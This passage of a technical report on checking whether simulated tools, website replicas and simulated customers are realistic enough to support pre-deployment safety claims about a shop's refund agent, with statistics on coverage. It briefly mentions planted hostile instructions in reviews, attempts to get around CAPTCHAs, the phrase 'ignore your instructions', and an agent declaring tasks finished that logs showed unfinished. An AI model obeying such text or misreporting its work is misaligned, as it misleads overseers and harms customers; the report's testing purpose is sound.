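If the discriminator is right 90% of the time, at least 80% of the simulated responses fail to match. If it is right 50% of the time, the lower bound is zero, so the test doesn't show whether any responses fail to match. This formula doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's discriminator, which compared complete turns in pairs, but its results are limited in the same way. It picked the real run 88.4% of the time against the simulator without aids, which established that this simulator was unrealistic. Its near-chance performance against the simulator with all the aids established only that this discriminator could not tell the difference.

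A discriminator can also score 50% while telling the two kinds of run apart perfectly, if it is always right about half the pairs and always wrong about the other half. In OpenAI's pairs, the runs differed in the agent (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) as well as in the tools. If the discriminator tended to mistake GPT-5.5's runs for real ones, this could have offset clues that the tools were simulated. Reporting the score separately for each tool and type of task would help reveal such patterns.

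Rare events are a bigger problem for safety claims. In the earlier example, the simulator is perfect except that it omits the time-outs that occur on 5% of refund calls, and each session has one refund call. A discriminator shown a real session and a simulated one can identify the real one in the 5% of pairs with a time-out, but can only guess in the other 95%. Its best possible score is therefore 5% + 47.5%, or 52.5%. The shop would need about 3,100 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing this score from guesswork. Yet if the agent pays again after every time-out, its failure rate rises to about 6.9%.

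Looking for time-outs directly takes much less work. If the shop examines 59 refund calls in the payment service's real log, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one time-out. Discriminators are more useful for finding differences that nobody thought to look for, especially if their choices come with explanations.

### Checking changes of state and refusals

To check whether a simulator updates stored data correctly, a tester needs to know what the data should contain after each call. Liu, Hui and colleagues took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran each call in code to obtain the correct result. They then gave seven language models the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. Each model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the stored data, without extended reasoning.

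The models got the resulting state right in 99–100% of calls that changed nothing, but in only 10–23% of calls that changed something. Their accuracy was 36–72% on calls that made one change, and no model exceeded 4% on calls that made five. When four of the models got the state wrong on calls with three or more changes, their response was still identical to the real one in 50–64% of cases, so an agent would have had no sign of the error until it next looked at the records.

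These scores exaggerate the danger in one respect, since a wrong timestamp counts as much as a missing refund. But the test was also easier than a full session, because the models received the correct state before every call, so their earlier errors did not carry over. Some of the groups of calls with more changes had only four to six samples. Newer models, or the same ones with reasoning, may do better. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 45.3% over all 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best general model, but it also scored close to zero on calls that made five or more changes.

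A refund can change the order's status, the list of refunds, the payment balance, the stock count and the time of the last update. The shop should therefore keep its simulated records in ordinary code and use the language model only to write free text. It should also score lookups separately from calls that change records. If 19 of every 20 calls are lookups and the simulator gets them all right, it can get every refund wrong and still be right 95% of the time.

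To check refusals, the shop needs examples of calls that the real system rejected. Wang and colleagues collected 50 real calls to Lark, a workplace application with chats and calendars. Half had succeeded and half had failed. A simulator might reject a meeting invitation only because it has no record of the person invited, so the researchers worked out from each call what records must have existed beforehand and loaded them into the simulator. If a call then succeeded in one system and failed in the other, the cause was the simulator's own logic.

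The study compared two simulators. The first was a language model given only the tools' documentation. The second was a set of programs, one imitating each tool, that a language model wrote using responses recorded from the live servers. Those responses came from calls made through test accounts. People wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to produce invalid ones with wrong types, missing fields, out-of-range values or contradictory parameters.

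| Outcome | Simulator with documentation only | Simulator built from recorded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted calls that Lark had accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Rejected calls that Lark had rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Agreement overall | 58% | 94% |

The second row matters most if the shop relies on a tool to refuse forbidden requests. The documentation-only simulator accepted 8 of the 25 calls that Lark had rejected, and the better one accepted 1. With so few calls, the better simulator's true rate of wrongly accepting such calls could be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also doesn't show that accepted calls returned the right content, although the text of the better simulator's responses was much closer to the original. Reconstructed records also can't reproduce an outage unrelated to them.

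The shop could copy this design before launch, because its staff have been looking up orders and issuing refunds for years. It should use different calls to build the simulator and to check it. It should also include calls with arguments of the right type but the wrong meaning, since simulators often accept these. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary code to check the format of each argument and a language model to check its meaning, for example to reject a company's name where the tool expects its stock-market symbol. The code caught every format error, but the language model caught only 63–71% of the errors in meaning, depending on which model was used.

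### Reusing real responses

A simulator can avoid some errors by returning a response that the real tool once gave. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, recorded calls to 993 tools on 240 public servers and built a simulator that reuses the results. If the agent's call is identical to a recorded one, it receives the recorded response. If the call is only similar, a language model decides whether a recorded response still fits, writes a new one modelled on the closest examples, or returns an error. Over 124,765 calls, the agents received:

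| Response | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Recorded response to an identical call | 33.1% |
| Recorded response to a call that the language model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| New response written by the language model | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

The researchers report that 78.9% of delivered responses were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. That percentage excludes errors, and only 51.5% of all calls received a real response. A byte-identical response may also be out of date, or the language model may have chosen the response to a different question.

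Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors could penalise an agent for finding a valid solution that nobody had recorded. They found that about 24% of the calls in successful runs departed from the recorded solution, so the simulator allowed some alternatives. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls departed from it in a major way, which suggests that most errors fell on calls that were wrong anyway. This is reassuring for training an agent to solve tasks with a known answer, but less so for a safety test, where the tester wants to see what happens when the agent leaves the expected path. If the agent tries to open another customer's order and gets an error because no such call is on record, the shop cannot tell whether the real system would have refused the request.

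The method also leaves out the shop's most important tool, the refund service. Lu and colleagues kept only servers that need no login and store no data between calls, and a refund service meets neither condition.

Another option is to let the agent read live records but simulate any call that would change them. Zhang and colleagues did this with the databases of tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench, where 6 of the 13 retail tools and 6 of the 12 airline tools only read data. For the shop, this would prevent invented orders. But the live database would not contain the simulated refunds, so the agent's next lookup would show the order as not refunded. The stand-in would have to add its simulated changes to each live record before the agent sees it. The shop would also have to protect the customers whose details the agent reads during tests.

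### Comparing verdicts instead of responses

Many wrong responses from simulated tools make no difference to whether the agent breaches policy. The shop can therefore check whether simulated responses change the verdict on a session. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check on GPT-4o's attempts at tasks from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The benchmark's official evaluator determined which attempts had succeeded. A language-model judge then assessed the same attempts twice, once using responses from the benchmark's own tools and once using simulated responses.

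The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with the benchmark's tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. In this sample, the judge therefore raised more false alarms with simulated tools but missed the same share of failures, though it may have missed different ones. The comparison is weaker evidence about live services, because the benchmark's tools are themselves stand-ins.

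Even with correct responses, the judge missed one failure in eight. If the shop's scoring procedure missed the same share and raised no false alarms, the 400 breaches it found would imply about 457 actual breaches, or 2.3% of sessions.

This design doesn't capture how the agent reacts to a wrong response, because the attempts are the same in both conditions. To capture that, a tester can run a set of sessions in the stand-in with an agent whose real record is already known. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 in their simulated coding environment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the resulting rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the error bars are narrow. After launch, the shop could run version 1 this way to check the stand-in it will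 use to test version 2.

### Choosing a check by the failure at issue

The shop should start from a particular breach and ask which tool response could cause or prevent it. A single realism score for the whole simulator is a poor starting point, because most calls are harmless lookups. The answer then determines the check:

| Failure at issue | Suitable check | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds an order twice because a record is wrong | Make the same change in the simulator and in a test copy of the order system, then compare the records | Share of changes with an error in a field that the policy depends on |
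| The agent makes a forbidden request and the tool ought to refuse it | Reconstruct the records behind real calls, including many that the system refused | Share of refused calls that the simulator accepts |
| The agent misreads an order or its delivery history | Replay recorded responses, or let the agent read live records | Share of all calls that received a real response |
| The agent reacts badly to a time-out | Count time-outs in the real logs and add them to the simulator | Rate of time-outs per refund call, real and simulated |
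| The scoring procedure misjudges a session because of simulated responses | Score the same calls with real and simulated responses | Missed breaches, separately from false alarms |
| Nobody knows which difference might matter | Use a discriminator that played no part in building the simulator | Its accuracy for each tool, with its reasons |

For double refunds, the shop could proceed as follows:

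1. Collect refund calls from the staff's logs, including refusals and time-outs. Set some aside for the final check.
2. Reconstruct the order records before each call, send the call to the simulator, and compare both its response and its records with the real ones.
3. Correct the simulator. The shop can program time-outs to occur at the rate in the logs, and run a separate batch of sessions with a time-out in every refund, so that it sees the agent's reaction many times.
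4. Repeat the comparison with the calls set aside. If 300 independent calls show no relevant mismatch, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate for calls of this kind is below 1%. With one refund call per session, mismatches of this kind could then raise the failure rate by at most 1 percentage point, out of the 3 points between the test result and the ceiling.
5. Rerun the agent's tests in the corrected stand-in.

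The fourth step assumes that the agent will make refund calls like those of the staff. But an agent might repeat a call within a second of a time-out. No member of staff ever did this, so the logs contain no real response to compare with the simulator's. The shop can check such calls only against the payment provider's test mode. Any response that it cannot check at all should go on its list of assumptions, and the run-time monitor should check for violations.

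## Checking website copies and simulated users against live sites and people

The shop can check a simulated refund tool by comparing each of the few fields it returns with those from the real tool. It cannot check a copied website or a simulated customer this way, because a page has hundreds of elements and two people with the same complaint will write different messages. Researchers have therefore mostly run the same agent on copied and live websites, or with simulated users and real people, and compared how many tasks it completes.

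### What a website copy keeps and leaves out

WebArena is a widely used set of hosted website replicas. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tedious tasks for agents on four of its sites: an online shop, a shop's management pages, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. One task is to add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. The copies have working menus, forms and search boxes. Testers can restore the database, so the correct answer to each task stays the same, whereas a live shop's product listings and review counts change too often for reliable scoring.

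Copies also break. Searches for places on WebArena's map site stopped returning results in April 2025, which is one reason Miyai and colleagues left it out.

Copies tend to lack pop-ups and cookie dialogs. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) also mention advanced date pickers, endless scrolling and content embedded from other sites. A live site can also display different content depending on the visitor's location. The sports network ESPN, for example, may hide whole sports in some countries.

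Most of these differences probably make an agent less successful without making it less safe. If the shop's agent worked through the staff's web pages, other omissions would worry the shop more:

| What the copy leaves out | A breach that the test could miss |
|---|---|
| Changing content | An order's status changes between the agent's lookup and its refund |
| Logins that expire | The agent loses its session halfway through a refund and starts again |
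| Anti-bot measures | The agent tries to get around a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out |
| Other users | A member of staff refunds the same order while the agent is working on it |
| Hostile text | A product review contains instructions for AI agents, and the agent follows them |
| Lasting consequences | A customer returns the next day, and the agent pays yesterday's refund again |

Testers can add some of these to a replica, for example by planting hostile instructions in a review. Testers normally restore the database after every session. To cover the last row, the shop should run some series of sessions on the same orders without restoring it.

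### The same models on copied and live sites

Miyai and colleagues also wrote 70 tasks of the same general kind for live websites and tried three models on them. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Model | Replica, 532 tasks | Live sites, 70 tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 points |

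The models ranked in the same order on the replicas and the live sites. The two stronger models succeeded about two-thirds as often on live sites as on replicas. GPT-4o did slightly better on live sites, though it completed only four tasks there. A tester therefore can't calculate the live rate by multiplying the replica rate by a constant. The ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-5 completed 22 live tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

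The 16.9 points do not measure the size of the fidelity gap, because the live tasks were different and nothing shows that they were equally hard. Miyai and colleagues add that the live results were hard to verify because site content changed, and that many sites blocked the agents.

Success rates can differ just as much between two tests on live sites. OpenAI reported that Operator, its web-browsing agent, completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 live sites. When Xue, Qi and colleagues tested Operator on 300 tasks across 136 live sites in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), it completed 61%. They found that many WebVoyager tasks were easy. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of the new tasks.

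Akkil and colleagues revised WebVoyager by removing ambiguous wording, specifying which site the agent had to use and fixing the scoring rules. Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, with success rates ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

Operator's success rate fell by 26 points in one of these comparisons and 18 in the other, even though neither involves a replica. GPT-5's 17-point drop could therefore be entirely due to the choice of tasks. Alternatively, the live tasks may have been easier and concealed a larger fidelity gap.

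A live benchmark also differs from deployment. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection and told the agents not to use Google Search, but a deployed agent may well encounter such sites and use Google Search.

### Preserved rankings and preserved rates

A stand-in preserves rankings if the agents that do better in it also do better in deployment. It preserves rates if each agent's rate is about the same in both.

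Suppose the shop tests two versions of its agent, which breach policy in 2.0% and 3.0% of simulated sessions. If their rates in deployment are 6% and 9%, the simulation has ranked them correctly, but both exceed the 5% ceiling. A correct ranking is enough for a company that only wants to choose the better version, as in Nubank's screening, or for researchers tracking progress, as Miyai and colleagues do, but the shop's claim requires the simulated rates to match those in deployment.

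Even the evidence that rankings are preserved is thin. Three models have only six possible orders, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. GPT-4o, at least, was also far from the other two models in ability. Developers more often compare versions that are nearly equal, and a small distortion could reverse their order.

### Changing the page and keeping the task

When the tasks and the sites both differ, a tester can't tell which difference caused a change in success. Two groups have built sites whose interface can change while the task stays the same.

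Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop for *TIMEWARP*, each in six designs from different periods of the web. Agents pursued the same 231 goals in every design, using the same articles and products. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the design, when it worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements. When it read the pages' HTML code instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8%. People completed 97.1% in every design.

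Training on a single design made a model less adaptable. After training on the oldest design, Qwen-3 4B completed 23.0% of tasks in that design but 9.7% in the one that resembles today's web, compared with 18.8% without this training.

These small models failed most tasks, so a larger commercial model may perform more consistently. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a replica by eye, since a person may find the copy and the original equally easy to use when an agent does not.

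*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes smaller changes. On its six imitation sites, a tester can replace one control, such as a pop-up calendar, with another, such as a field for typing the date, while keeping the instructions and the conditions for success the same. The difference in success between the two versions measures how sensitive the agent is to that control. The published results don't separate the original tasks from the altered ones, so the benchmark so far provides a way to measure this sensitivity but no measurements of it.

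It does offer a better way to score agents. The sites log every relevant event, such as adding an item to a basket, and a program checks the log against the events that the task requires. One agent declared every task finished, but only 59% were finished according to the log. The shop should likewise score its agent on what its systems recorded, not on what the agent reports. A log also keeps steps that don't show in the final database, such as an improper refund that the agent later reversed.

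### Simulated customers compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced tau-bench's simulated user with 451 people in the United States, who played customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then ran the same GPT-5.2 agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers being too cooperative. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used a polite expression in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when the agent asked and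 needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow instructions, not to greater realism.

A simulated user can also produce results similar to a person's while writing quite differently. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated users and with people. The average difference was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, the closest simulator, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people.

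Instructing a simulated user to act more like a person can make it less realistic in other ways. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its politeness became closer to that of people, but the average difference from people in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

The participants in this study were role-playing and had no order of their own at stake. The researchers also kept only conversations that GPT-5 judged to follow the instructions well enough. This filter may have removed some of the most awkward customers, so the true difference could be larger.

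The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulated users on 375 tasks. Its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulated user. They had no human participants, but they checked whether each simulated user followed its script. The most common departure was giving information before the agent asked for it. For example, one customer opened the conversation with a name and telephone number.

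This habit changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful sessions the agent made about one fewer tool call. For a safety test, the omitted step may be the important one. The shop's agent should establish who the customer is before discussing an order, but an agent that doesn't ask will still pass if every simulated customer begins with a name and an order number.

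### Errors by task difficulty and dialect

*Lost in Simulation* compares simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks and an agent running on GPT-4o. To select the tasks, the researchers ran every task five times with a simulated user, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some easier ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The average difference across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points. In the comparison across countries, which covered participants aged 18 to 34, tests with simulated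 users consistently overestimated success on the two easiest levels.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the study selected them. A task on which the agent really succeeds one time in five will fail in all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the tasks labelled 0% were easier than they looked. Likewise, some of those labelled 100% were harder. The selection method doesn't explain the 21-point overestimate at the 60% level. The agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks, so chance would tend to make tasks that scored 60% look slightly too hard. But with three tasks per level, the overestimate may depend on those particular tasks.

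The study also found large differences between groups. Among its American participants, it compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated users' average success rate over the six levels is 50% because of how the tasks were chosen.

| Participants | Success with people | Average error across levels |
|---|---|---|
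| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

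For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation predicted the overall success rate of 50.6% almost exactly. But its predictions for individual levels were off by an average of 11.7 points, and the overall figure was accurate only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Similarly, the shop's simulated customers might give the right failure rate overall but the wrong one for gift returns, and the overall rate would then become wrong when the mix of requests changed. A single correction to the overall rate would also leave the estimate too low for some groups of customers.

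Both studies tested only one agent with people, so they don't show whether simulated users would rank several agents in the same order as people would. Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing agents in simulation repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the ranking holds.

### From task success to safety failures

Researchers count completed tasks mainly because benchmarks supply the correct answers. The shop's claim is about policy breaches, which don't necessarily track task success. An agent that gives up at the first difficulty completes few tasks and rarely breaches policy. When a live site blocks the agent, it completes fewer tasks and has fewer opportunities to do harm.

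If the answer key is right, tau-bench's success rate sets an upper limit on how often an agent makes a lasting forbidden change to the database, because the check of the final database counts any such change as a failure. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent failed 36.4% of tasks with people, so at most 36.4% of those sessions can have contained such a change. That limit is much too high to support a ceiling of 5%. Many of the failures may have been harmless, since the participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures.

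*Lost in Simulation* also reports how often the agent took actions beyond those in the answer key, which is more relevant to safety. This happened in 5.6% of tasks with simulated users and in 7.6% to 13.3% with the various groups of people. An extra action could be a cancellation nobody requested, but it could also be harmless or something the participant asked for. If the simulated figure comes from five runs of the 18 tasks, it is five sessions out of 90, so the difference could be due to chance.

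None of these studies counts unsafe actions both on a copied website and on the live one. Such a study would be difficult, because the researchers would have to let the agent do real damage or stop it just before it did any. Williams and colleagues did count misbehaviour when they compared OpenAI's replays with production, but their comparison involved no copied websites or simulated users.

The studies of task success are still useful to the shop. Real customers write less, reveal information later and object more than cooperative simulated ones, so the shop's agent will meet situations that its tests never created. Changing the customer or the site often moved success rates by more than 10 points. The shop has a margin of only 3 points, and there is no evidence that breach rates are steadier than success rates. But the shop cannot assume that breaches will rise by a similar amount, or at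 all. Simulated customers written to be unusually devious could cause more breaches than real ones.

### A paired check for the shop's agent

People can safely talk to an agent whose refunds aren't real, so the shop can compare breaches directly:

1. Write 600 customer briefs in the same mix as the test sessions. Each one states what the customer wants and knows. Some customers should ask for something forbidden, such as a refund after the deadline or details of another person's order.
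2. Run each brief twice, with the same version of the agent, the same simulated tools and the same starting records. A simulated user plays the customer in one run and a person does so in the other. The participants should resemble the shop's customers, including older people and those who write in a second language.
3. Give reviewers the complete logs without telling them which customers were simulated.
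4. Count the pairs in which only one of the two runs contains a breach.

If the true rates were 2% with simulated customers and 5% with people, 600 pairs would give the shop about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Lost in Simulation* allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, so 600 conversations would take participants roughly 90 to 100 hours in total, which is manageable.

Suppose the reviewers find the following:

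| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Breach in both runs | 3 |
| Breach only with the person | 21 |
| Breach only with the simulated customer | 9 |
| No breach in either run | 567 |

The agent breached policy in 12 sessions with simulated customers (2.0%) and in 24 with people (4.0%). The difference is 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. Tests with simulated customers therefore probably miss some breaches, and the shop can't tell whether its 3 points of room are enough. With 2,400 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.9 points, which is just within the 3 points but leaves almost no room for mismatches in the simulated tools. The shop can also use the pairs later to correct the estimate from its 20,000 simulated sessions.

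The shop should carefully read the 21 conversations in which only the person's session went wrong. If the customer kept asking after several refusals in 14 of them, the shop should make its simulated customers more persistent, then use new briefs and new participants to check whether the change helped. Zhou and colleagues likewise advise using separate conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. Their trial with GPT-5-mini shows that correcting one habit can make the results worse.

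This check doesn't measure how people behave when their own money is at risk. A customer who has really lost an expensive parcel may argue for longer than a paid participant, so the shop should still list customers' persistence as an assumption.

If the agent worked through web pages, the shop would also need pairs of runs on the replica and the live site. Both runs should use the same instructions and success conditions, and the shop should copy the order data just beforehand so that the records agree. On the live site, software can stop the agent before it confirms each refund and record the attempt. The shop has to count blocked sessions separately. If the live site blocks 40 of 100 sessions and the agent attempts an improper refund in 2 of the other 60, the rate among sessions where it could have attempted one is 3.3%. Dividing by 100 would give 2.0%, and the live site would seem to match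 the replica only because it blocked so many sessions.

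## Arguing that the tests cover the situations of deployment

Even with perfect tools and lifelike customers, a simulation gives no evidence about situations the testers never set up. The shop therefore has to argue that its 20,000 sessions include the situations real customers will bring, and estimate how often customers will bring situations the tests missed.

### Coverage of types and coverage of sessions

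Suppose the shop lists 200 types of session, such as "parcel late, customer wants a refund", and tests 190 of them, or 95%. If the ten untested types, which include gift returns, account for 10% of real sessions, the tests cover only 90% of sessions. The shop needs the 90% figure because its claim is about a share of sessions.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts software testers, who usually try to cover a program's inputs and outputs uniformly, with testers of AI systems, who need to cover the way people will use the system after release. Covering every type of session still matters when testing for serious breaches, because the agent may do the most harm in a rare type.

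Both figures are relative to the range of use that the shop stated in its claim and list of assumptions. Each type of session must also be narrow enough that testing one session gives evidence about others of that type.

### Four ways to build a test set

**Lists of hazards.** The testers list what could go wrong and write tests for each entry. Tuan and Sanyal use a list of six kinds of attack: overriding the agent's instructions, extracting data, bypassing regulations, confusing the agent about its role, exploiting its limits, and social engineering. They compared four ways of generating tests, and each covered 88–91% of the list. But a list this short is easy to cover, and resisting one attack is little evidence that the agent will resist another of the same kind. A list also omits any hazard that nobody thought of.

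Testers choose features of the environment, such as the customer's language or the state of the order, and vary them systematically. Six features with four values each give 4,096 combinations, but a few dozen sessions are enough to include every pair of values from different features. The minimum is 16 sessions, because there are 240 such pairs and each session contains 15. This approach may miss a failure that requires three particular values together, and it omits features the testers did not choose.

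If testers draw sessions at random from logs of past use, requests appear in their natural proportions. Testers also don't have to anticipate each failure, which Williams and colleagues consider a main advantage of replaying real conversations. The shop has years of logs from its staff, but these omit whatever is new or very rare, as well as situations that only an agent creates. For example, customers who never told a member of staff to "ignore your instructions" may well try it on software.

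**Generation from an ontology.** An ontology is a structured description of a field's concepts, rules and roles. Tuan and Sanyal propose a procedure that writes, for each rule, at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, the procedure adds cases just above and below the threshold. For a 30-day refund period, the shop would test requests on days 29, 30 and 31. The procedure then writes attacks for every action the agent is allowed to take. Coverage here means the share of rules with at least one test.

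To evaluate the idea, Tuan and Sanyal had a language model write 15 sets of 30 tests under each of four conditions, for regulated industries in the United States and Vietnam. They checked the tests against 125 legal requirements. They also planted 25 faults, such as a wrong threshold, in the instructions of the agents being tested.

| Information the model had when writing tests | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
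|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| A grid of five personas and six kinds of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The only statistically significant advantage in coverage was the ontology's over the persona grid. This advantage recurred when two other models wrote the tests. The low fault detection of the ontology-based tests did not recur with those models, but the tests still detected only 51% and 56% of the faults.

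The comparison put the ontology at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers withheld 30% of its rules from the model to avoid testing it on its own material. Other features of the design could have favoured the ontology. The same author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. In the main experiment, one model both wrote and judged the tests. The researchers acknowledge that a rule missing from the ontology is a systematic blind spot. A test set could cover 100% of the ontology's rules and still omit the missing rule.

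The shop's policy is short enough for testers to write cases for every rule by hand, but only the logs show how often each kind of request occurs. The shop should therefore estimate its failure rate from logged requests and use constructed cases to look for rare, serious breaches. If it pooled the results, the estimated failure rate would depend on how many difficult cases the testers happened to write.

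### The failure rate of the uncovered part

Let c be the share of deployment sessions that belong to covered types, f_c the failure rate in those sessions, and f_u the failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate F is then:

F = c × f_c + (1 − c) × f_u

More tests of covered types make the estimate of f_c more precise, but without further evidence f_u could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If f_c is 2.0% and the agent fails in every uncovered session, the shop's claim is true only if uncovered types account for at most 3.1% of sessions. If the shop could show that f_u is at most 40%, the claim would hold with an uncovered share of up to 7.9%.

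The shop can also shrink the uncovered share by having the agent pass unfamiliar requests to staff. If 4% of sessions are of untested types and the software detects three-quarters of them in time, 1% remain uncovered. To show that the software detects them, the shop would have to leave some types out when designing this check and then test whether it catches them.

### Estimating how often unseen types will occur

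The shop can estimate how often types it has never seen will occur, even though it can't list them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines their estimate as the fraction of items in a sample that appear exactly once.

Suppose the shop's staff take 5,000 random sessions from the logs and sort them by type. They find 100 sessions that are the only one of their type. The estimate is 100 / 5,000, so about 2% of future sessions will be of types that don't appear in the sample. The reasoning is as follows:

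1. Remove one of the 5,000 sessions and imagine that it is the next to arrive.
2. Its type is new, compared with the other 4,999, only if it was the sole session of that type.
3. This is true of 100 of the 5,000 sessions, so a randomly chosen one would have been new 2% of the time.
4. If future sessions come from the same source, the next real session is in almost the same position. The only difference is that 5,000 sessions came before it instead of 4,999.

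If the shop tests every type in the sample and the agent breaches policy in 2.0% of those sessions, its overall failure rate is between 1.96% and 3.96%. Types outside the sample could add up to 2 percentage points, which is two-thirds of the shop's margin. If the rate in covered sessions doubled to 4.0% with real people, as in the example of paired conversations, the upper limit would be 5.9% and the tests would no longer support the claim.

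The estimate of the unseen share has its own error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for a sample of n items. For 5,000 sessions, that means a typical error of at most 1.1 percentage points. If the estimate is 2% and is too low by 1.1 points, the true unseen share is 3.1%, the most the shop can tolerate. Sorting 20,000 sessions instead would halve the limit on the typical error.

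The sessions also have to be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. A customer who contacts the shop three times about one strange problem makes that type look established, so the shop should count such contacts once. Summer logs may not represent December sessions. The usual estimate also assumes that the shop fixed the sample size in advance. If staff sort sessions in batches and stop when the estimate looks low enough, they are more likely to stop after a batch that makes it low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* develops an estimator that remains valid whenever the testers stop.

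The definition of a type is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the only types are "order question" and "refund", no session will be the only one of its type and the estimate will be zero, but if every new wording counts as a type, the estimate will be close to 100%. The shop should write its sorting rules before counting and base them on what its policy depends on, such as who is asking, what state the order is in and what the customer wants done. Whether sessions of one type are alike to the agent is still a judgement.

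The shop can also restrict the estimate to types of session in which the agent could do harm. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes this version, which counts only the "interesting" items that appear once. If 30 of the 100 one-off sessions involved refunds or personal details, about 0.6% of future sessions will be of unseen types in which the agent could breach policy. Unseen types could then add at most about 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate, rather than 2, provided that the agent can't breach policy in the other unseen types. The same method can estimate how often new kinds of breach would appear. If the 400 breaches in testing include eight kinds that occurred once, about 0.04% of further sessions in the stand-in would contain a new kind.

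### Reweighting when the mix differs

Tests often contain a different mix of sessions from deployment, sometimes because testers deliberately included more difficult ones. The shop can correct for this by calculating a failure rate for each type and weighting it by that type's share of real sessions. With three broad groups instead of many narrow types, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Test sessions | Breaches | Failure rate in tests | Share of real sessions |
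|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 35% |
| Refund requests | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% | 40% |
| Disputes after a refusal | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% | 23% |
| Types without tests | 0 | none | unknown | 2% |

The first three rows contribute 0.35 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 3.0% + 0.23 × 5.5%, or about 2.6%. The last row adds between 0 and 2 percentage points, so the overall rate is between 2.6% and 4.6%. The raw rate of 2.0% was too low because disputes make up 10% of the tests but 23% of real sessions.

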